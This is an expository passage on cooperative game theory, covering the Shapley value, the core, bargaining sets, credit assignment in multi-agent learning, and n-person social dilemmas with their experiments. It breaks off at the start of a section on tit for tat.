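Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof that Aumann gives starts by breaking a game into simpler ones, each of which yields a fixed amount only if certain players are all present. The example breaks into four simple games, which yield 90 if A and B are present, 80 if A and C are, 70 if B and C are, and −120 if all three are. The negative amount corrects the total from 240 to 120. The first three axioms require the necessary players in each simple game to split its amount equally, and additivity allows the results to be summed. A therefore receives 45 + 40 − 40 = 45.

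Aumann considers symmetry, the null player condition and additivity weak requirements that are easy to accept. He considers efficiency much stronger, because real bargaining can end in waste. Additivity is also stronger than it seems. In this game, (50, 40, 30) satisfies the other three axioms, since no two players are interchangeable, nobody is a null player and the shares add up to 120. Someone who thinks two deals could end differently when negotiated together than when negotiated separately has a reason to reject additivity, and with it the argument for (45, 40, 35).

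### Contribution or stability

Under the Shapley value, A and B receive 85 between them. They could earn 90 without C, so the division lies outside the core. C receives five more than in the core because the Shapley value is an average that includes the 80 C would add to A alone and the 70 C would add to B alone. A and B would lose only 30 if C left the full coalition.

Aumann describes the value as a "reasonable compromise" and the core as a set of divisions that are "stable" in a certain sense. If the players ask an arbitrator to reward contributions and agree to be bound by the decision, the arbitrator has a good argument for (45, 40, 35). But if A and B remain free to leave, C would do better to accept 30 than to insist on 35 and end up with nothing.

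The core and the Shapley value can differ much more. In the earlier market for a painting, when both buyers would pay up to 3, the core gives the seller the entire gain, but the Shapley value gives her 2 and each buyer 1/2. Aumann discusses the reverse case, with one buyer and two sellers, and attributes the sellers' zero shares in the core to cutthroat competition.

The conflict disappears in *convex* games, where a player always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group inside it. The Shapley value of a convex game is always in the core. The example isn't convex, because A adds 90 to B alone but only 50 to B and C.

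### Objections and counter-objections

*The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games* (Aumann and Maschler, 1964) proposed a less strict test than the core. The *bargaining set* takes the coalitions as given and contains the divisions for which every objection has a counter-objection.

In *The bargaining set*, Maschler, Solan and Zamir describe an objection as one player's claim to deserve part of another player's share. The objector supports the claim by naming a coalition that excludes the other player, in which the objector would receive more and no partner would receive less. The other player makes a counter-objection by naming a coalition that excludes the objector. In that coalition, the player and every partner must receive at least their present shares, and any partner the objector also approached must receive at least what the objector offered.

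Suppose A and B form a pair and plan to split their 90 equally, leaving C with nothing. A can object by proposing to work with C instead, since the two can earn 80, of which A would keep 48 and C would get 32. To answer the objection, B would have to offer C 32 and still keep 45, which requires 77. B and C can earn only 70 together, so B has no answer, and the 45–45 split is not in the bargaining set.

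Now suppose A receives 50 and B receives 40. If A asks for 51 and offers C the remaining 29, B can keep 40 and offer C 30. If B asks for 41 and offers C 29, A can keep 50 and offer C 30. Each player can answer any objection from the other, so the division is in the bargaining set. No other split between A and B qualifies. If A received less than 50, A would have an objection that B could not answer, and if A received more, B would have one that A could not answer.

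By the same reasoning, A and C would split their earnings 50–30, and B and C would split theirs 40–30. Each player gets the same amount in either pair. Theorists call these amounts *quotas*, and a game in which every pair earns the sum of its members' quotas is a *quota game*. The quotas match the core here only because 50, 40 and 30 add up to the 120 that all three can earn together.

The Shapley division fails this test when all three work together. A can object to C's share by leaving with B, taking 47 and giving B 43. To keep 35 and match B's 43, C would need to earn 78 with B, but together they can earn only 70.

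Bezalel Peleg proved in 1963 that the bargaining set, unlike the core, always contains at least one division if the given coalitions can provide every member with at least what they could get alone. In the three-person majority game, where the core is empty, the bargaining set includes an equal division among all three players. If players 1 and 3 threaten to leave and take a half each, player 2 can keep a third and still offer player 3 a half. Player 1 could then make another offer, but the bargaining set allows only one counteroffer. This limit makes the definition usable, though somewhat arbitrary.

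### The kernel

The *kernel*, which Morton Davis and Michael Maschler introduced in 1965, replaces the exchange of objections with a measure of each player's strength. The *excess* of a coalition is what it could earn minus what its members receive now. Player *i*'s strength against player *j* is the largest excess of any coalition that includes *i* and excludes *j*:

*sᵢⱼ(x) = max { v(S) − x(S) : i ∈ S, j ∉ S }*

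Here *x(S)* is the total that the members of *S* receive under the division *x*. A division is in the kernel if any two members of the same coalition are equally strong against each other. Their strengths may differ only if the weaker player already receives no more than they could get alone, and so has nothing further to give up.

With a 45–45 split, A's best alternative is a coalition with C, which has an excess of 80 − 45 = 35. B's best alternative has an excess of 70 − 45 = 25, so A is stronger. With a 50–40 split, both alternatives have an excess of 30, so the division is in the kernel.

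The kernel always lies within the bargaining set. Theorists first regarded it as an aid to studying the bargaining set, according to *The Least Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Sets of Large Games*. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura survey both concepts together with a related one, David Schmeidler's *nucleolus*. The nucleolus selects a single division by making the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. For all three players in the example, that division is again (50, 40, 30).

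### Voting power in a small legislature

Suppose a legislature has nine seats and needs five votes to pass a law. Party P has three seats, and parties Q, R and S have two each. A coalition with at least five seats wins everything, so its value is 1. Any other coalition has a value of 0.

To calculate the Shapley value, we imagine the parties joining a coalition one at a time in random order, and credit the one whose votes bring the total to at least five. If P joins first, it has only three votes. If it joins second or third, its votes complete the majority. If it joins last, the others already have six. P is decisive in two of four equally likely positions, so it has half the power with a third of the seats, and the other three parties have one sixth of the power each.

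Aumann used a legislature with these proportions to examine Israeli politics. The Labor Party had about a third of the votes, many smaller parties shared the rest, and Labor had held the four main ministries since the founding of the state. The calculation shows how a third of the votes could be enough for such dominance. But one country's history is weak evidence for the theory, because it could have many other explanations.

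Small parties can also gain from staying apart. If two parties have three seats each and three others have one each, Aumann's method gives each large party 3/10 of the power and each small one 2/15. The small parties together have 2/5, but if they merged, there would be three equal parties and their joint power would fall to 1/3. He suggests this may explain why Israel's religious parties had not united. But the method treats every order of joining as equally likely, so it would overstate the power of a party that nobody is willing to govern with.

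Voting power doesn't settle how the partners in a particular government should divide its posts. If P and Q govern together in the first legislature, the theories give these shares:

| Basis of the division | P's share | Q's share |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 50% | 50% |
| Number of seats | 60% | 40% |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern solution | 67% | 33% |
| Bargaining set | 50–67% | 33–50% |

The sociologist William Gamson expected partners to divide gains in proportion to the resources they bring, which gives the 60–40 split. *On Game Theory and Coalition Formation* (Shenoy, 1977) analysed Gamson's theory alongside mathematical ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution gives P twice as much as Q because P can replace two small parties in a majority. Q's threat to govern with R and S limits P's share in the bargaining set. If P took 70%, Q could keep 31% and offer R and S 34.5% each. P could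 not match either offer without reducing its own share.

### How people divide the money

In 1952, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering presented one of the first experiments on games with more than two players at a conference in Santa Monica. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993) describes it as a small study of several such games. To get clear predictions, the experimenters sometimes severely restricted the bargaining by concealing opponents' identities and allowing only a few kinds of bids and replies. Participants earned money in proportion to their payoffs.

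The theories received mixed support. Participants in symmetric positions often agreed on equal shares, and the experimenters recommended using asymmetric games in later studies, where no division is obviously fair. They also advised against keeping the same group together, because people treat a series of games as one long game. The results left Milnor disillusioned, according to a passage from *A Beautiful Mind* quoted in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015). He remained a RAND consultant for another decade but lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction.

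The equal splits have at least two possible explanations. Participants may have cared about fairness as well as money, as the experimenters' advice suggests. They may also have divided the money equally because an equal split stands out. Thomas Schelling thought that people who need to coordinate look for such an answer. He asked respondents how they would divide $100 with a partner if each had to write down a claim without communicating and both would get nothing if the claims added up to more than $100. Claiming $50 is an obvious choice even for someone indifferent to fairness.

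The 90–80–70 game meets the experimenters' recommendation, since its players are not in equal positions. But it can't distinguish the kernel from the bargaining set, because both give the same division of earnings for every pair. The two can differ in larger games, as they do in the legislature. In *Test of the Kernel and Two Bargaining Set Models*, Horowitz and the psychologist Amnon Rapoport used four- and five-person games to tell them apart. Twelve groups bargained through a computer-controlled system, and the researchers compared the outcomes with the kernel, the bargaining set and a narrower version called the competitive bargaining set.

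James Kahan and Amnon Rapoport later brought this research together in *Theories of Coalition Formation* (1984). The book covers situations in which people can talk openly and negotiate freely over what they earn jointly. It combines mathematical theories with theories from social psychology and examines the psychological assumptions behind each. For example, the kernel assumes that people compare what they could gain elsewhere, while Gamson's rule assumes that they compare what they contributed to the coalition.

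Selten and Kuon (1993), in *Demand Commitment Bargaining in Three-Person Quota Game Experiments*, tested quotas directly. Their games resembled the example, except that all three players could not work together. The theory therefore predicted that whichever pair formed would divide its earnings by quota, which in the example would mean 50–40, 50–30 or 40–30. The quotas predicted no better than *equal division payoff bounds*, which are minimum shares based on what players could get from simple equal splits. A's minimum, for instance, might be 45, half of what A and B can earn together. A range is easier to hit than an exact figure, so a fair comparison has to account for the range's width.

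The core has predicted results better in experiments that let three people bargain freely over partners and shares at the same time. Groups formed the grand coalition much more readily when the core was not empty, and their divisions were often in the core. Most of the other divisions passed a weaker test, which requires that no coalition could make all its members better off by splitting its total equally. Both (50, 40, 30) and (45, 40, 35) pass this test. Equal shares of 40 fail, because A and B could leave and take 45 each.

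No theory predicts the results best in all these experiments. The core is a good guide in free bargaining when it isn't empty, but equal division also has a strong influence. The exact quotas have no clear advantage over bounds derived from equal division.

### Whether a failed prediction refutes advice

Anatol Rapoport's view that normative results are not predictions is a defence of these theories. On this view, three people who take 40 each do not refute the core, just as someone who adds up a bill wrongly does not refute arithmetic. Shenoy similarly calls his own models "(conditionally) normative".

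This defence works well for the Shapley value when an arbitrator uses it as a standard of fairness. The best way to challenge the arbitrator is to challenge an axiom, for example by arguing that a member who contributed nothing should still receive a little. Researchers can ask people whether they accept the axioms, and widespread rejection would count against the advice, whereas a failed prediction would not.

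The defence is weaker when the core is used to advise someone who has to bargain. Suppose an adviser relies on the core and tells A to hold out for 50. If B resents the demand and leaves with C to split 70 equally, B gets 35 instead of 40, and A gets nothing. An adviser who knows that people behave this way should give A different advice. The theorem about the core would still be true, but the first adviser would have been wrong to assume that B cares only about money.

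As with the prisoner's dilemma, an adviser might reply that B's resentment changes the payoffs and therefore the game. Roth raises a similar possibility about the early experiments, where concerns about fairness may have overwhelmed the monetary rewards. The reply is reasonable if someone can measure those concerns beforehand and use them to predict the next result. If the adviser adjusts the payoffs only after a prediction fails, no experiment could count against the theory.

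### Credit among learning agents

Programs that learn from rewards face a similar problem when a team receives a single reward. If several robots clear a warehouse, the team's score doesn't show which robots helped and which one blocked an aisle. A robot that did nothing gets the same reward as the others. Researchers call the task of working out who contributed what *credit assignment*.

To use the Shapley value, a programmer treats each agent as a player. A coalition's value is the reward the team would earn if only its members took part and the other agents did nothing or followed some default behaviour. The programmer calculates each agent's average contribution and trains the agent on that amount instead of the team's full reward. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this approach to SQDDPG, a 2020 algorithm by Wang and colleagues.

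Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because every possible coalition needs a trial run or an estimate. The agents also change as they learn, so the values go out of date.

A common remedy is to average each agent's contributions over a random sample of orders. In the 90–80–70 game, A's contribution varies from 0 to 90 across the six orders, with a standard deviation of 35. The typical error of an average over *m* random orders is therefore 35/√*m*, or 3.5 for 100 orders and 1.75 for 400, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Sampling isn't needed for three players, who have only six orders, but it helps with ten, who have more than 3.6 million. The number of orders to sample depends on how much an agent's contribution varies, so a large team doesn't necessarily need many more than a small one.

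Another remedy is to estimate coalition values without running every team. Han and colleagues did this in 2022 with trained models of how the environment changes and what rewards follow. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* attributes the unstable training of earlier methods to the need to learn so many coalition values. It proposes training the estimates to satisfy Shapley's axioms directly. *Shapley Machine* (2025) applies the same approach to teams in which the programmer controls only some of the agents, and reports that it was effective in experiments.

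Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to teams of language models. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes using Shapley shares in the later training of such models as an open problem. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes full estimation of every agent's credit as infeasible for a team with one planner and several workers. Its method, SHARP, instead credits each worker with the difference between the reward for a completed run and the reward for the same run without that worker.

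In the 90–80–70 game, this shortcut gives A 120 − 70 = 50, B 120 − 80 = 40 and C 120 − 90 = 30. This is the division in the core. It differs from the Shapley value because the shortcut counts only what each player adds when arriving last. The credits don't always add up to the total, and they can miss useful work. If two workers independently find the same correct answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero, while the Shapley value would give each of them half.

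In SHARP, part of the planner's reward is a fixed multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. A worker that did harm therefore has the same effect on this part as one that did nothing, which gives the planner little reason to distinguish between them.

*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) bases credit on the core. Programs in a training run can't leave to form another team, so the purpose of stability here is to ensure that no group of agents receives less credit than it could have earned alone. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) relies on the Shapley value having the same property in convex games. Agents with overlapping skills can easily violate convexity, since a second agent with the same skill often adds less than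 the first. In such a team, as in the 90–80–70 game, the programmer may have to choose between crediting average contributions and giving every group at least what it could earn alone.

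## Why groups fail to act in their common interest

The theories of coalitions assume that people keep their agreements. Without that assumption, a group can end up with a bad outcome even when its members know which outcome would be best for all of them and don't dispute how to share it.

In *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1974) illustrated this with a three-player game. Each player privately puts a blue or a red poker chip in an envelope. A blue chip earns its owner $1 and affects nobody else. A red chip earns its owner $2 and costs each of the other two players $1. The table shows what one player gets.

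| The other two choose | Payoff for blue | Payoff for red |
|---|---|---|
| Both blue | $1 | $2 |
| One blue, one red | $0 | $1 |
| Both red | −$1 | $0 |

Red pays $1 more than blue in every row, and it is the only choice that can't lose money. But if all three players choose red, the fines cancel the earnings and nobody earns anything, whereas they would have earned $1 each if all three had chosen blue. A player who switches from blue to red gains $1 and costs the other two a total of $2, so each red chip lowers the group's total by $1.

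### The prisoner's dilemma with many players

Dawes calls a game of this kind a *social dilemma*. Suppose that *n* players each choose to cooperate or defect and that payoffs depend only on how many do which. Let *C(k)* be the payoff to a cooperator when *k* players cooperate, including that one, and let *D(k)* be the payoff to a defector when *k* players cooperate. The game is a social dilemma if

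*D(k) > C(k + 1)* for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, and

*C(n) > D(0)*.

Under the first condition, a player does better by defecting than by cooperating when *k* others cooperate, whatever the value of *k*. Under the second, everyone prefers full cooperation to full defection. In the chip game, *D(k) = k* and *C(k) = k* − 2 in dollars, so a player always earns $1 more by defecting, but each player earns $1 if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects.

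In most familiar examples, each additional cooperator benefits everyone else, whether they cooperate or defect, and raises the group's total payoff. The definition requires neither of these features, and Dawes constructs four-person games that have one without the other. Some theorists call a game an n-person prisoner's dilemma only if it has both, so the term's meaning varies slightly between books.

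The chip game is also equivalent to a set of two-person games. Henry Hamburger proved in 1973 that if *C* and *D* are straight lines when plotted against the number of cooperators, each player in effect plays a separate prisoner's dilemma against every other player. In the two-person version of the chip game, two blues earn 50 cents each and two reds earn nothing. If the colours differ, red earns $1 and blue loses 50 cents. A blue player who faces one blue and one red therefore wins 50 cents in one game and loses 50 cents in the other, which gives the $0 in the table.

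However, players in the group game must make the same choice in all of these pairings at once. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, argued that this makes the repeated two-person game a poor model of most social dilemmas. In a two-person game, all the harm from a defection falls on one person, who knows who caused it and can retaliate in the next round. In a larger group, the harm is spread over many people, the defector may stay anonymous, and anyone who defects in reply also hurts the people who cooperated.

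### The public goods game

A *public good* is something that people can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air. In the *public goods game*, each of *n* players has one unit of money and either keeps it or contributes it to a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund by *m* and divides the result equally among all *n* players. If *k* players contribute, the payoffs are:

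- Contributor: *mk/n*
- Non-contributor: *1 + mk/n*

A contributed unit becomes *m* units, of which the contributor gets back *m/n*. If *m* is less than *n*, the contributor gets back less than one unit and would have done better to keep it, whatever the others did. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with *m*, and if nobody does, each ends up with 1. Everyone therefore prefers full contribution if *m* is greater than 1. Together, these two requirements give the condition for a dilemma:

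*1 < m < n*

With four players and *m* = 2, for example, each contribution returns half a unit to the person who made it. Everyone gets 2 if all four contribute and 1 if none do. If only one player holds back, that player gets 2.5 and the contributors get 1.5 each. If *m* were 4 or more, nobody would lose by contributing, so there would be no dilemma. If *m* were 1 or less, the group would gain nothing from the fund.

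The chip game has the same incentives as a public goods game in which three players each have $2 to contribute and *m* = 1.5. Every payoff is $2 higher in the public goods game, so the differences between payoffs are the same in both games.

People may still see the two games differently. Dawes calls the chip game a "take some" game and compares choosing red to polluting. In his "give some" game, each of five players either keeps $8 or gives $3 to each of the others. Each gets $12 if everyone gives and $8 if everyone keeps, but a player always earns $8 more by keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a similar distinction by the philosopher Philip Pettit between free riders, who enjoy what others have contributed, and foul dealers, who gain by hurting others. An applicant who lies to get a job that several equally qualified people want is a foul dealer. In his 1974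 paper, Dawes left the question of whether people behave differently when the same dilemma takes a different form to experiments.

### The tragedy of the commons

*The Commons Dilemma Game* by Dawes argues that if car owners could decide for themselves whether to buy an anti-pollution device, each would have a reason not to. One device costs its buyer money but makes no appreciable difference to the air, whether or not other people buy theirs. Yet every owner would prefer that everyone bought one rather than that no one did.

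The biologist Garrett Hardin had made this argument famous in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), developing a point from an 1833 essay on population by William Lloyd. Hardin imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

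Dawes illustrates the argument with numbers. Ten people each graze one bull weighing 1,000 pounds on a pasture that can just support them. If one owner adds a second bull, every bull's weight falls to 900 pounds. That owner now has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, but each of the others has lost 100, and the total has fallen from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

Suppose each further bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal and nobody may own more than two. The second owner to add a bull gains 700 pounds, the third gains 600, and adding a bull remains worthwhile until eight owners have done it. By then there are 18 bulls weighing 200 pounds each. Each owner began with 1,000 pounds of cattle, but the eight with two bulls now have 400 pounds each and the other two have 200 each.

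A group faces a true dilemma only if its total loss is larger than the individual's gain. Hardin described the harm from an extra animal as a fraction of −1 for each herdsman, and the owner's gain as nearly +1. Dawes points out that the total harm must therefore be more than 1. Otherwise the extra animal only moves wealth from the other herdsmen to its owner, perhaps with a net gain. Dawes also contrasts Hardin's herdsmen with Adam Smith's butchers and bakers, who benefit other people by pursuing their own interests. In his view, Hardin and Smith described different situations and did not disagree about self-interest.

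Many real resources can also take some use without harm. A lake can absorb a little waste, and leaving a pasture empty benefits nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats such cases as threshold problems and compares them to voting. Suppose that 25 people support a proposal that needs 13 votes, and that each would take the trouble to vote if doing so secured the win. Voting is worthwhile for one of them only if exactly 12 of the others vote. In one equilibrium nobody votes, and in others exactly 13 people do. Not voting isn't always the better choice, so this is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma. But a voter who doesn't know how many others will vote may still reason that one more vote probably won't change the result.

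A government could end a dilemma by changing the payoffs. In the chip game, a fine of more than $1 for choosing red would make blue the better choice for everyone. Hardin recommended such "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", but Dawes objects that somebody has to pay for the enforcement. If policing the chips cost 30 cents per player, three players who all chose blue would end up with 70 cents each instead of the dollar they could have had by cooperating without it. If it cost more than $1 each, they would be better off leaving the dilemma in place.

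### How the size of the group matters

Adding players to a public goods game changes the incentives. If *m* stays at 2, a player's return on each unit they contribute is 0.67 in a group of three, 0.20 in a group of ten and 0.02 in a group of a hundred. To keep that return at 0.5, the organiser would have to raise *m* to 5 for ten players and 50 for a hundred. If everyone then contributed fully, each member of the larger group would receive far more than each member of the smaller one. Comparing small and large groups therefore means little unless we know which payoffs were held constant.

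David Messick's union game shows how a larger group can give each person less reason to contribute. Each worker can pay a fixed cost to join a union. If the union succeeds, every worker receives a prize, including those who didn't join, and its chance of success equals the proportion who join. Suppose that joining costs $5 and each worker's prize is $100. In a workforce of *n*, one more member raises the chance of success by 1/*n*, which is worth $100/*n* to that member. A worker can therefore expect to gain by joining if there are fewer than 20 workers and to lose if there are more. The economist Mancur Olson had reached much the same conclusion in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

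Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer disputed this conclusion in 1970. A contribution matters when the group would otherwise just fall short, and they saw no general reason for that to be less likely in a large group. Dawes replied that a candidate for city council is more likely to lose by exactly three votes than a candidate for governor is. His reply is convincing for elections, because the range of possible margins widens as the electorate grows. But members of some large groups may still have good reason to expect a close result.

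Group size alone can reduce cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, kept the main payoffs the same in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In one version, each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Between these extremes, payoffs depended on the share of other players who cooperated. Games lasted a random time, averaging one minute, and players could change their choice at any moment. The average cooperation rate fell steadily with group size, from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, but larger groups did not.

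The researchers attribute the fall to uncertainty about the other players. Suppose cooperation will last only if everyone starts by cooperating, and each of the others has a 90% chance of doing so. In a pair, a player then has a 90% chance of a good start. In a group of nine, all eight others have to cooperate, so the chance is only 43%. This explanation applies only when the game is repeated. In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about the money has no reason to consider what they will choose.

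In a 1980 review, Dawes found that researchers had consistently reported less cooperation in larger groups, but many of them had changed the payoffs along with the group size. He considered a 1976 study by Phillip Bonacich and colleagues the most careful. It compared groups of three, six and nine while keeping constant both the gain from defecting and the benefit each cooperator gave every other player. Full cooperation was therefore worth more in the larger groups, yet people cooperated less, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

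Public goods experiments have given mixed results on the effect of group size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite one by Nosenzo and colleagues (2015), in which groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when each contribution brought a low personal return, but less when it brought a high one. In another, by Diederich and colleagues (2016), 1,110 people played in groups of 10, 40 or 100, and the larger groups contributed more. These results count against the idea that large groups always do worse. Larger groups may sometimes contribute more because some people care about the total good they do, which can increase with the number of people who benefit from a contribution.

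Dawes also questioned whether researchers should always hold the payoffs constant. Outside the laboratory, a larger group often spreads the harm from a defection more thinly, so a comparison that removes this effect may leave out much of what makes large groups different.

### Weak dilemmas and the Largest Number game

Anatol Rapoport used several related games to find out which features of a dilemma people respond to. In a *weak prisoner's dilemma*, defecting is never worse than cooperating but is sometimes only equally good. For example, two players might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4. A lone cooperator gets less than 1 in the ordinary, or strong, version but can get exactly 1 in the weak version. In that case, a player facing a defector loses nothing by cooperating.

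In this example, mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing alone. So is the outcome in which one player defects and the other cooperates, because the defector would lose by switching and the cooperator would gain nothing. This contradicts the Stanford Encyclopedia's statement that mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of a weak dilemma. Someone who expects the other player to defect has no financial reason to defect in return, although they may not want to be exploited.

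The *Largest Number* game has no equilibrium. In a simple version, three players compete for a prize of $60 divided by the largest number anyone names. Whoever names the largest number wins, and players who tie share the prize. If all three name 1, they get $20 each. A player who names 2 instead wins $30 alone, but then another player can name 3 and win $20. Someone can always gain by naming a larger number, so the prize keeps shrinking, even though it is easy to see that the three would do best as a group by all naming 1.

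### The volunteer's dilemma

In the *volunteer's dilemma*, one person's help is enough for everyone. Suppose a street loses power and somebody needs to call the electricity company. Each resident gains *U* if at least one person calls, and anyone who calls loses *K*, which is less than *U*. If nobody calls, everyone gets nothing.

Unlike a player in the chip game, a resident who knows that nobody else will call does better by calling. As *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* notes, there is an equilibrium for each player in which that player volunteers and the others do not. All of these outcomes are efficient, since a second call would waste effort. The difficulty is choosing the volunteer, because, as in the majority game, rules that treat everyone alike can't settle who takes which role.

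If the residents can't coordinate, each might leave the decision to chance. Let *q* be the probability that a given resident doesn't call. Someone who calls is certain to get *U − K*. Someone who doesn't call gets *U* unless all *n* − 1 of the others also stay silent, which happens with probability *qⁿ⁻¹*. Leaving the decision to chance makes sense only if both choices are equally good:

*U − K = U(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)*

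This simplifies to *qⁿ⁻¹ = K/U*, so *q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1))*. Nobody calls if all *n* residents stay silent, and the probability of that is

*qⁿ = (K/U)^(n/(n−1))*.

The table gives the results when helping costs half the benefit.

| Players | Chance that a given player volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | just under 50% |

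Each extra player makes the others so much less likely to help that the chance of nobody helping rises. As the group grows, that chance approaches *K/U*, the ratio of a helper's sacrifice to the benefit, so it remains small if the sacrifice is relatively small. When the sacrifice is one tenth of the benefit, the chance is 1% for two players and about 8% for ten. A player's average payoff is *U − K* in a group of any size, the same as if that player had volunteered.

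Runestone Academy's *Volunteer's Dilemma* describes a classroom version of the game. Each student writes down 1 point or 5 points and receives that number if at least one student writes 1. Otherwise everyone gets zero. A student who volunteers by writing 1 gives up 4 of a possible 5 points, so the formula predicts that a class of 20 would get nothing about 79% of the time.

These figures assume that everyone has the same costs and benefits and uses the same probability. If costs differ, the equilibrium becomes hard to believe. Suppose that helping costs Ann 20% of the benefit and Bob 50%. Ann will leave her decision to chance only if Bob stays silent 20% of the time, and Bob will do so only if Ann stays silent half the time. Bob therefore volunteers more often than Ann, although helping costs him more. Two people who know each other's costs would probably expect Ann to help. The formula suits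 strangers better, because they have no way to tell themselves apart.

### Rapoport's experiments with groups

Rapoport and colleagues published an early experiment on a three-person dilemma in 1962. The participants played for points in two sessions of three to four hours each. According to Dawes's 1980 review, cooperation was low, and the researchers thought it lower than in comparable two-person games, though they had no strict way to compare them. The participants talked to one another during the break between sessions, which the researchers hadn't intended, and then cooperated much more. Since the researchers were studying choices made without communication, they noted the increase but otherwise ignored the results after the break. Talking may have caused the increase, but by then the participants also had several hours of practice.

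More than twenty years later, Rapoport led a two-year project at the University of Toronto on *social traps*. Rapoport (1986), in *Research Report*, defined these as situations in which individual and collective rationality call for different actions. The term came from John Platt, who used it for behaviour, such as smoking, that brings an immediate reward and a later punishment, but Rapoport's definition doesn't require this delay.

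In *Experiments with N-Person Social Traps I*, Rapoport (1988) reported on four games that people played only once: the strong and weak prisoner's dilemmas, the volunteer's dilemma and Largest Number. He recruited students, professionals, business people, employees and foreign visitors. Some received minimal instructions, and others full instructions that warned them about the trap.

People with full instructions avoided the traps more often, but the difference was slight in every game except the strong prisoner's dilemma. Largest Number had the lowest rate of cooperation even though the cooperative choice was obvious, and full instructions did not significantly raise it. This suggests that failing to see what was best for the group was not the main problem. In the simple version above, a single player who names 2 leaves everyone who named 1 with nothing, so even a player who understands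 the game may not want to rely on all the others.

Business people made the fewest cooperative choices and foreign visitors the most. Rapoport warned that self-selection might account for the foreign visitors' result. Visitors who agree to take part in an experiment may be unusually cooperative, in which case their choices are weak evidence about foreign visitors in general. The same caution seems sensible for the other groups of volunteers.

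He also gave 60 people the opportunity to organise themselves into cooperative groups of five, each with a good chance of winning $1,000. Only 30 did so, but some of the others may have been willing. If one reluctant person can prevent a group from forming, half of all randomly chosen groups of five would fail even if 87% of people were willing. Still, willing people could in principle have looked for each other, so the result shows how easily people can miss a large shared gain.

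In the second study, *Experiments with N-Person Social Traps II* (Rapoport, 1988), groups played a seven-round version of the tragedy of the commons. The players could draw money from a shared pool, which doubled each round if they left it alone. The best plan for the group was to take nothing for six rounds, by which time the pool would be 64 times its original size, and then divide it equally. Rapoport considered the game's equilibria too complicated to calculate. Some groups received full instructions, which included the best plan.

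None of the 16 four-person groups or the two three-person groups achieved the best result. The only two-person group did, collecting $38.40 in the last round after receiving full instructions. If that was the whole pool, it had started at 60 cents. Full instructions raised cooperation on several measures across the experiment, but not enough for any larger group to hold out until the end.

One reason four people might find this harder than two is that the pool doubles each round, so in round six it is half its final size. If the rules allow one player to empty it, a member of a four-person group could take half the final amount then instead of waiting another round for a quarter. A member of a pair would get half either way, so would gain nothing by taking it early. In the last round, players in groups of any size are tempted to claim more than their share.

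The experiment included only one pair, so it can't show that pairs do better in general. That pair may have succeeded because of its size, its instructions or the two people in it. The result for the four-person groups is firmer. Although 0 successes out of 16 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%, it does show that full cooperation was uncommon under these conditions, as Rapoport had concluded in his 1986 summary.

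Rapoport had only modest results from explaining the trap, in contrast to two experiments that Dawes describes, in which participants also couldn't talk to each other. The experimenter read some of them a 938-word sermon on group benefit, exploitation, whales and ethics. Those who heard it cooperated about as often as people in earlier experiments who had been able to discuss the dilemma. The sermon combined logic with emotional appeal and social pressure, and participants may have inferred from it what the experimenter wanted, so we can't tell which part worked. Rapoport's instructions may have mainly helped people understand the dilemma, rather than made them feel obliged to cooperate.

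People also disagree about which choice is intelligent. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) reviews experiments that first measured how much participants cared about other people's outcomes. Those who cared mainly about their own outcomes took significantly more from shared resources. In one series of n-person prisoner's dilemmas, cooperators were more likely than defectors to attribute cooperation to intelligence, and defectors were more likely to attribute defection to it. Cooperators and defectors who are told they are in a social trap may therefore draw different conclusions about the intelligent thing to do.

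## Reciprocity in repeated games with more than two players

Explaining a social trap helped Rapoport's participants only a little. People who meet repeatedly can also escape one by making each choice depend on what the others did last time. The best-known rule of this kind is *tit for tat*, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous choice.

### Tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments

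At the end of *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965), Rapoport and Chammah proposed future experiments that would pair a participant with a confederate of the experimenter. The confederate would follow a fixed program, such as always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random or playing tit for tat. Kopelman quotes their assumption that tit for tat would "elicit cooperation rather effectively". *Game theory in biology* points out that the book didn't discuss whether the students in its experiments had played anything like tit for tat.

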